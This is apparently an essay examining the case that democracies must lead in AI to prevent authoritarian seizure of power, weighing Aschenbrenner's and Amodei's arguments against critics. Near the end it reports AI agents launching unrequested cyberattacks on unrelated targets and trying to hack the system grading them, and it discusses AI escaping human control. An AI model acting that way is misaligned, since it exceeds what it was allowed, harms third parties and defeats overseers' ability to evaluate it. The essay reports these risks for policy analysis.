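# The argument that democracies must lead in AI to prevent authoritarian seizure of power

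## Who argues for a democratic lead in AI, and the argument in outline

Several prominent people in the AI industry argue that democracies should build the most capable AI systems before autocracies do. They worry about AI-enabled power seizure, in which a person, party, company or state uses AI to take or keep power, at home or over other countries, without the consent of those ruled. Their remedy is a democratic lead, which is how many months or years of progress AI developers in democracies are ahead of those in autocracies. In practice, the leading democracy is the United States, and the autocracy they have in mind is China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

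Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have argued that democracies must lead in AI to prevent an authoritarian seizure of power. Both argued that autocracies would keep building AI whatever democracies did, so a democracy that slowed down would only change who ended up with the power. Fear of a power seizure is more often a reason for slowing AI down, because nobody can seize power with a system that hasn't been built. Much of the disagreement is about what other countries would do. Amodei has since moved part of the way towards favouring a slowdown.

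### Conquest from abroad and takeover from within

"Power seizure" can mean that an autocracy with better AI overpowers other countries, by force or the threat of it, or that a president, faction or company uses AI to take over a democracy from within. A democratic lead directly addresses conquest from abroad but does nothing by itself to prevent takeover from within. It could increase that risk, because it puts the strongest systems within reach of the people best placed to misuse them.

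Amodei drew a similar distinction in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which treated international conflict and the internal structure of nations as separate problems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranked the actors that might use AI to seize power by the severity of the threat. He put the CCP first. He put democracies that are competitive in AI second, although he wants to arm them with AI, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large datacenters and AI companies.

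Both kinds of seizure would rely on AI replacing people who now carry out a ruler's orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out cruel or unlawful orders. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak the order or change sides, and a ruler will fall if enough of them desert. This restrains dictators even where no court or parliament does. AI could gradually remove that restraint. Software that reads every message could replace informers and analysts, and armed drones directed by a few operators could replace troops.

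Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, imagined the end point as a single leader commanding a robotic army and police force programmed for perfect obedience, with no risk of a coup or popular revolt. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, likewise argued that authoritarian rulers have historically been limited by their dependence on human enforcers. The ruler need not start out as a dictator. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that even in a democracy, a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which professionally trained humans would be more likely to object. He also argued that because governments need their populations to keep the economy running, citizens have less leverage over them when AI can do their work.

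### The two authors and their interests

Aschenbrenner was an initial member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems much smarter than their supervisors. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. The company accused him of leaking sensitive information, according to the New Yorker column *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026). Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed after sharing a memo on security with the board, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). He says that he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants institutions that can find and correct their mistakes, which a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would not do.

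A month after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in the AI build-out. Its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026 and fell to around $10 billion the same month, when chip stocks dropped and its lenders demanded cash, according to a CNBC report, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). He therefore stands to gain from the spending on computing power that his essay urges. He and Amodei are also not independent of each other. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is the fund's largest private holding (晓静, 2026, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*), and Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is Amodei's chief of staff (Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

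Aschenbrenner's more recent statements concern timing and markets. In a letter to investors of 24 November 2026, he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*); Cassidy gives 2030 as the date in the original essay. *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*, a New Yorker profile from the same month, quotes him predicting that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life still feels a little normal. None of these statements revises his case for a democratic lead, and the 2024 essay remains his fullest account of it.

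Aschenbrenner's plan needs both fast progress in AI and a government that treats it as a national emergency, and so far he has predicted the progress much better than the government's response. Dubach checked the essay against events up to May 2026 and found that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of its political predictions had failed or the opposite had happened. The US government had not merged the leading AI companies into a national project, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. The US had also loosened its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to countries such as China. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines have yet to pass.

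Amodei wants AI to be built. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would hand it to authoritarian powers. His company, Anthropic, has adopted the same view as policy. In its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, it listed first the need to ensure that democratic societies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries do not use it for global military dominance.

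His commercial interest is clear. Anthropic sells AI models and asks governments for tighter export controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities. Both measures would hold back Chinese competitors. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a positioning statement by a man selling the technology he warns about. Shahid Khan Naeem extends the charge to the whole industry in Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), arguing that Silicon Valley uses the contest with China to resist efforts to rein in its power.

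That last charge fits Anthropic less well than it fits the industry as a whole, since Amodei has asked for mandatory outside testing of the strongest models and for the government to have the power to block their release. He has also named AI companies as a danger, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the chief executive of one. An interest in a conclusion does not make it false, but it is a good reason to check the factual claims, about chips or the size of the lead, against people who are not selling AI.

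### The main texts

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. One chapter argues that the United States must win the contest for superintelligence.
- **October 2024:** Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of it concerns the benefits of AI, but one section proposes an "entente strategy": a coalition of democracies that gains an AI advantage, denies chips to adversaries and shares the benefits with countries that join.
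- **January 2026:** Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on risks, with a long section on the misuse of AI for seizing power.
- **May 2026:** Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which contrasts a US lead of 12 to 24 months with a neck-and-neck contest.
- **June 2026:** Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which pairs the coalition plan with proposals for limiting what governments and companies may do at home.
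- **September 2026:** Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow the rate of capability gains while keeping the US lead.

### The argument in five steps

Aschenbrenner and Amodei make arguments with the same structure about slightly different kinds of AI. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Amodei sets a somewhat lower bar with "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

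1. Whoever first builds AI at this level gains a decisive advantage, a margin of power so large that rivals cannot resist.
2. An autocracy with that advantage could make its rule permanent and spread it to other countries.
3. Autocracies would not stop building such AI if democracies did.
4. Democracies must therefore get there first, with a margin large enough to pay for caution.
5. The democracy that leads will stay democratic.

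The argument depends on each step. If advanced AI gave only the kind of advantage that earlier technologies gave, a democracy could fall behind for a few years and recover, so it would lose little by being cautious. Aschenbrenner thinks leadership in stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, for example, is desirable but not strictly necessary.

The argument warns of two dangers from autocracies, permanent repression at home and expansion abroad, and each needs separate support. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critic of Amodei objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country threatens anyone else. This objection weakens the inference from how the CCP treats its own citizens to how it would treat other states, but it does not address the fear of permanent repression inside China.

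Amodei wrote in January 2026 that autocracies "would simply keep going" with AI development, and Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful. If they are wrong and a verifiable agreement to slow down together is possible, democracies have an alternative to racing China, and the case for hurrying is much weaker.

The argument differs from plain nationalism in that it treats a lead as a margin for caution. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that its holder can "cash in" parts of it, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment to make sure that humans can still control the systems. Amodei describes a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building more carefully. It follows that a leader who never uses the lead to take more care gets none of the safety that was supposed to justify it.

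Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei lists the last step as a premise, though the conclusion depends on it and both recognize that it could fail. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist the temptation to crush dissent, and he puts his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the US Constitution. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Without this step, the argument shows only that someone inside the winning country will hold a decisive advantage, not that the public will have any say in how that person uses it.

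### Why "race advocate" is an imperfect label

The physicist Max Tegmark, a sharp critic of this position, calls one camp within AI safety "Race to superintelligence safely", meaning people who think superintelligence is inevitable and would therefore rather their own side build it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he reports that some supporters of the entente strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that the strategy runs against US national security interests.

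Aschenbrenner calls the competition a "race" and says the free world must prevail in it, but he also thinks the risks are greatest when the race is tight. He writes that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a two-year lead would give it time to deal with problems as they appeared. Anthropic also fears a tight race, because when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate in case they fall behind.

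Anthropic also objects to the word "race", arguing in its 2026 paper that it can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good, when the contest for advantage will continue. Yet the same paper later describes the pursuit of AI leadership as in large part "a race for compute". A more substantial problem is that there would effectively be a finish line if the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI gained an advantage that nobody could overcome. Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before somebody pulls irreversibly ahead. Amodei himself warned in January 2026 of a runaway advantage, in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and rivals struggle to catch up.

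"Advocates of a lead" describes both men better than "race advocates", because they want the leading country to be far enough ahead that it can take some care. "Race advocate" has fitted Amodei even less well since September 2026, when he asked the leading companies, including his own, to slow down.

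## How a lead is supposed to prevent dictatorship

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both start from the claim that a country a few years ahead in AI could defeat any country behind it in a war, and could therefore decide which kinds of government survive. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War.

### The Gulf War comparison

In 1991, a US-led coalition won its ground war against Iraq in 100 hours. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as the defenders to break such positions, but the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. *Situational Awareness* puts the losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, and 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, which gave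 the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with longer range at night and in dust storms.

He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He assumes that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years' worth of new weapons, and a lead of two or three years would match the gap between the coalition and Iraq. The conclusion depends on that rate. If AI only tripled the speed of military research, a two-year lead would equal six years of progress at the normal pace, far less than the coalition had.

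Amodei reaches a similar conclusion. In June 2026 he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He expects such a gap to matter because self-improving AI could give the leader a runaway advantage, and because defending against AI will require comparably strong AI. He thinks a country's drones and cyberdefences could not match the quality or quantity of an attacker's systems without an AI workforce of similar size and skill.

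Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks this account leaves out too much. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI running in more of its factories and vehicles. He agrees that some gaps would be dangerous, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure with software that American systems could not detect or counter. But even with a better model, a country that wants a drone fleet still has to find the minerals, build the factories, supply the energy and train the military units.

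Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI would solve robotics too, and that rapidly multiplying robot factories would build billions of drones. That may happen, but the factories would take time to build, and a rival could respond in the meantime. Cyberattacks avoid this delay and depend less on future industry than any other route to a decisive advantage, because software needs no factory. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might let the leader shut down an opponent's forces within months of building the first superintelligence. Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND raised a similar possibility before a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers.

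Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI improving through numbered levels. In their view, advocates of racing seem to assume that some level lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone one level below. Dominance may instead require a very large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance.

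A gap that large would also be hard to create, because rivals can copy a model by distillation or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Rapid self-improvement by AI could still create an enormous gap, but it would also increase the risk that humans lose control of the AI, and then no government would hold the advantage. They do not consider these points conclusive, but they think a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose.

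Economic modelling also leaves open whether a lead would be temporary or permanent, because the quantities that determine this are still very uncertain. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across all kinds of intellectual work. Under some assumptions the technology spread and the follower caught up, but under others even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance. That could happen without self-improving AI, because the leader's systems collected more data as more people used them, and its profits paid for more infrastructure. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was still small.

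### Nuclear deterrence

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker in return. To remove that threat, an attacker must find and destroy almost every missile launcher and submarine before they can fire. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman therefore argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear deterrence.

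Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could. Better sensors might locate even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Amodei is less certain. He suggests that AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also describes ways to conquer a country whose nuclear weapons still work. An attacker might use AI surveillance and propaganda to take it over so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to retaliate. Or the country's leaders might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone invasion.

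Specialists disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would survive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could undermine it by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think it will probably hold (interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours, 2026). Edward Geist doubts a disarming strike would work because AI could help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. He says AI may be a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

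*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack or defeat its army with drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly could also prevent that retaliation. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to foresee from current technology, but only a strategic monopoly would leave a nuclear power unable to resist. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls deterrence, rather than AGI itself, the most important element of the race.

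Amodei responds that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. This is a good reason for democracies not to fall far behind, since even a small chance of conquest is worth guarding against. But it does much less to show that a lead would let them dictate terms to China, because a US president who was 90% sure of being able to disarm China would still be accepting a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation.

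### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Aschenbrenner notes that no past dictatorship has been permanent. Dictators have lost power when their soldiers deserted them, when their people revolted, and when other countries defeated them. Lock-in would mean that AI had closed off all of these routes.

Obedient robot forces would not desert, and mass surveillance would stop revolts before they started. Amodei describes AI that reads all of a country's electronic messages, and perhaps listens to conversations in person, then lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection. Propaganda could then leave fewer dissidents to find. Amodei imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over many years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. A decisive military advantage would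 also protect the regime from defeat from abroad.

Surveillance is the best-supported part of this forecast, because China already uses AI to monitor people, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. The part about propaganda is more speculative. Amodei cites people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots, but these cases are weak evidence that a government could choose what most of its citizens believe.

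The claim that an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent is also stronger than the claim that it would be severe. A robot army has to take orders from somebody, so a ruler's death could still start a struggle over who commands it. Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system. If so, a regime that relied on robots would be vulnerable to a country with better AI, and a democratic lead might help bring it down.

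But a regime that trails the United States in AI can still use it to repress its own people, who have no powerful AI of their own. Amodei concedes that even if several countries had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, the world could divide into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each very difficult for its own population to overthrow. He thinks this kind of repression may be the default outcome inside China. The CCP could therefore be several years behind and still make its rule permanent. Withholding chips might delay that, though Amodei expects a delay of only a few years. A lead can protect democracies from conquest, but the leading country would have to do something more with it to end an existing dictatorship.

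### What the leader would do with its advantage

Aschenbrenner would use the lead to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States was going to win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology. He also hopes the offer would dissuade a losing rival from a last-ditch attack on American AI projects.

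This deal would make the United States and its allies safer, but people in China would still live under the CCP, whose lock-in Aschenbrenner fears, and the CCP would have some of the benefits of superintelligence. China would also have to trust a country strong enough to break its promise at any time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when the leading country cannot credibly commit to not using AI to dominate its rivals.

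Amodei's entente strategy is more ambitious, because it aims to promote democracy. The coalition he proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* would seek "robust military superiority" and keep gaining support until its worst adversaries were so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and taking a share of the benefits. He hoped this could let democracies keep the upper hand permanently, an outcome he called an "eternal 1991" after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

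Amodei expected change inside autocracies to come mainly from free information, because repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent. Democracies could offer news and AI services that censors could not block, including an AI adviser as skilled at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei called this a long fight in which victory was not assured. He acknowledged that similar hopes had failed before, when American policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China.

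In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) supports the plan and suggests offering Beijing AI goods and services on condition that it ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement for democracy. These two stages conflict because China's leaders have little reason to accept a bargain that is supposed to end with their removal. They can read about that goal, since both Amodei and Corr have published the plan.

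In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a version that is less demanding of other governments. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making machines, defend one another, and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit less naturally aligned countries that met its standards. Members would not have to be model democracies, since they would qualify largely by how they used AI.

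This gives a mildly authoritarian government a reason to restrain itself. A government that depends on mass surveillance would have to give up something that keeps it in power, so the offer is least attractive to the regimes that worry Amodei most. If they refuse to join, he wants the coalition to contain and outcompete them. Containment could stop them from conquering their neighbours, but their own citizens would remain under their rule.

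### China's intentions and the security dilemma

The fear of conquest also depends on what China would do with a decisive advantage. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that countries should be judged by whether they are aggressive, and that the United States is the greater threat by this test. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after September 11, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force, and says China has done nothing comparable.

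Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, but he points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, and Beijing's stated aim of taking Taiwan. The Current Affairs article does not mention Taiwan, which is the most obvious difficulty for its argument. China's past restraint is also limited evidence, because American military power has made aggression risky, and a country that no longer feared retaliation might behave differently. The same is true of the United States, so this is also a reason to worry about any country gaining such an advantage.

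Whether China is trying to win is also disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing towards AGI. Aschenbrenner had already argued that China would mobilise once its leaders understood what was at stake, and that the United States should plan for that.

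An American lead could make China more dangerous even if China has no plans for conquest. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. The Current Affairs article criticises Amodei for ignoring this problem, and notes that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. According to Bauschard, if Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned that China might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development.

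Nuclear weapons would make such a crisis worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. A weaker state that was losing ground might even automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", but argues that a close race would be even more dangerous. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks parity would be safe. However, the wide lead that would let the United States be careful would also frighten China the most. China would need reassurance while it still had time to attack, but Aschenbrenner would offer his deal only once an American victory was clear.

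In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose a less threatening approach. They consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States because it rests on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, since the United States would have less need to reach AGI first if it could survive a rival's breakthrough.

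Treating AI as a matter of national survival may help to create the danger. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had responded to threats to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that they tended to fail to address these threats when they put national security ahead of humanity's. After the Second World War, for example, fear of losing an arms race helped to defeat proposals for international control of atomic energy. Aschenbrenner's insistence that "the United States must win" encourages governments to think about AI in the same way. If they do, they will be more likely to see each other's research as a threat and to distrust any shared limits.

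The threat may be real, and American silence would not stop a Chinese programme already under way. But the framing is a problem even for people who believe in the threat, because they want the leader to use some of its lead for safety, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake may not recognise that it has a lead. The United States went on building the atomic bomb after Germany's project had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when it was ahead.

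## Whether slowing down would forfeit the lead

Amodei warns that autocracies "would simply keep going" if democracies stopped developing AI altogether. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But a country can slow down without stopping, and China might progress more slowly if it had fewer American chips and fewer American advances to copy. Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down therefore depends on how far ahead it is and how fast China would move in the meantime.

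### Whether a treaty could hold

If the United States and China both agreed to slow down, the United States could be more careful and keep its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign it would also understand what it could gain by cheating.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads each. Secretly building more would have gained either side little, because the other could still have destroyed it. Abolishing nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a country that secretly built a few would face rivals that had none. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness. If a lead of a few months were decisive, a secret crash programme could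 give one side a decisive advantage, and each side would race for fear that the other had already started. He adds that naval limits after the First World War made a fast-changing situation less stable, and that governments have done badly at climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem.

This argument is strongest when both sides are already close to superintelligence, the case Aschenbrenner has in mind. If both stopped well short of it, a side that cheated might need years and an enormous data centre to reach it, and the other side could resume work when it found out. An early agreement would therefore be more stable than a late one.

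Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, have proposed an agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments do not trust each other. Training would probably be easier to check than research, since large training runs need many chips and much electricity. By contrast, Aschenbrenner thinks one person could explain the key algorithms behind a leading model to another in an hour-long call.

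### What a lead can pay for

Without a treaty, a leading country that slows down out of caution shortens its lead. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would leave a country that began only two months ahead four months behind.

A partial slowdown costs less, and the cost also depends on the rival's speed. Suppose the leader starts *L* months ahead. For the next *T* months, it works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, and the rival works at a fraction *g*. The lead is then:

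*L* + (*f* − *g*)*T*

The table applies this to a six-month lead and a slowdown lasting 12 months. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Leader's speed (*f*) | Rival's speed (*g*) | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months |

If the leader slows down, a rival that copies it may slow down too, even without an agreement. If half of the rival's progress came from copying and the leader halved its speed, the rival would have half as much to copy and would fall to three-quarters of its normal speed. If the leader blocked copying altogether, the rival would fall to half its normal speed, unless it could replace what it lost with its own research.

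Theft could make it riskier for the leader to pause. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole a model capable of doing AI research, it could use that model to improve its own systems, and might overtake the United States by taking less care. If a leader with poor security paused after such a theft, it would give the thief time to catch up.

The formula also gives every month of progress equal weight. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the months just before superintelligence could matter more than the years before them. That is a reason to save the lead for those months, although the temptation to race would be strongest then.

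### How large the lead is

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. It thought quick action could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, as in its hopeful scenario for 2028. Even if China did not slow down, a year of American progress at half speed would only cut a 12-month lead to six months.

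Anthropic's optimism comes mainly from the shortage of chips in China. It cites an analysis of the production plans of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. By that analysis, Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites another study's estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

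In 2024, Aschenbrenner had expected stronger competition. He thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate AI chips at scale within a few years, and that it might then build bigger training clusters than the United States because it could add electricity capacity much faster.

With so few chips of their own, Chinese companies might be expected to trail by more than a few months. Anthropic's explanation is that they get around the export controls:

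- **Smuggling:** US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Offshore data centres:** The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. US export law does not prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them.
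- **Distillation:** Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already use, so it exaggerates their disadvantage. If those chips and distillation explain why China is so close, better enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably. But Anthropic also says Chinese companies have world-class talent. Tighter controls would achieve less if the companies' own research explains more of their progress than Anthropic thinks.

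Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an outside group that models how AI might develop, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead was "nowhere near that long". This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of the current lead, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. It also leaves open whether 12 to 24 months is achievable.

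US policy has not consistently protected the lead. In January 2026, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in a Bloomberg interview, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an earlier statement on American AI leadership, he had rejected the argument that state AI laws would give China the lead, saying the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips. By July, Anthropic was warning that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

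### Tegmark's "suicide race"

A lead is useful only if the leader can control what it builds. Tegmark expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line, unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks an American race to AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would cut corners on safety.

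If Tegmark is right, the United States has nothing to gain by building AGI first. But it would not be safe if it alone stopped, because a Chinese system could also escape human control. He therefore wants each country to adopt its own safety standards. These would let companies build "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and use for specific goals, but before building potentially uncontrollable AGI, companies would have to show with numbers that the danger was acceptably small. Regulators already require such numbers for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

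Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt these standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. The two governments would not have to trust each other at first, but they would both have to believe that AGI was too dangerous to build. A government that thought it could control AGI might treat its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

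Amodei is less pessimistic about control. In January he called misaligned AI a real risk, but rejected the view that theory alone shows it to be inevitable, or even probable. A slowdown makes sense if it reduces the expected harm from loss of control by more than it increases the expected harm from authoritarian dominance. In a made-up example, slowing down cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 10% but raises the risk of authoritarian dominance from 5% to 10%. Someone should then favour slowing down unless they think authoritarian dominance is at least twice as bad as losing control.

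A dictator cannot rule through AI that nobody controls, so if China were likely to lose control of the AI it built, its winning the AI race would be less likely to produce a permanent dictatorship. Anyone who gives dictatorship as the main reason to hurry must therefore be fairly confident that AI built in a hurry will still obey its owners.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei wrote in January that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September he had seen enough to change his mind about the pace of development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

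The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He noted that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

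Some of the pressure came from people who had worked on the technology. Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the rate of capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

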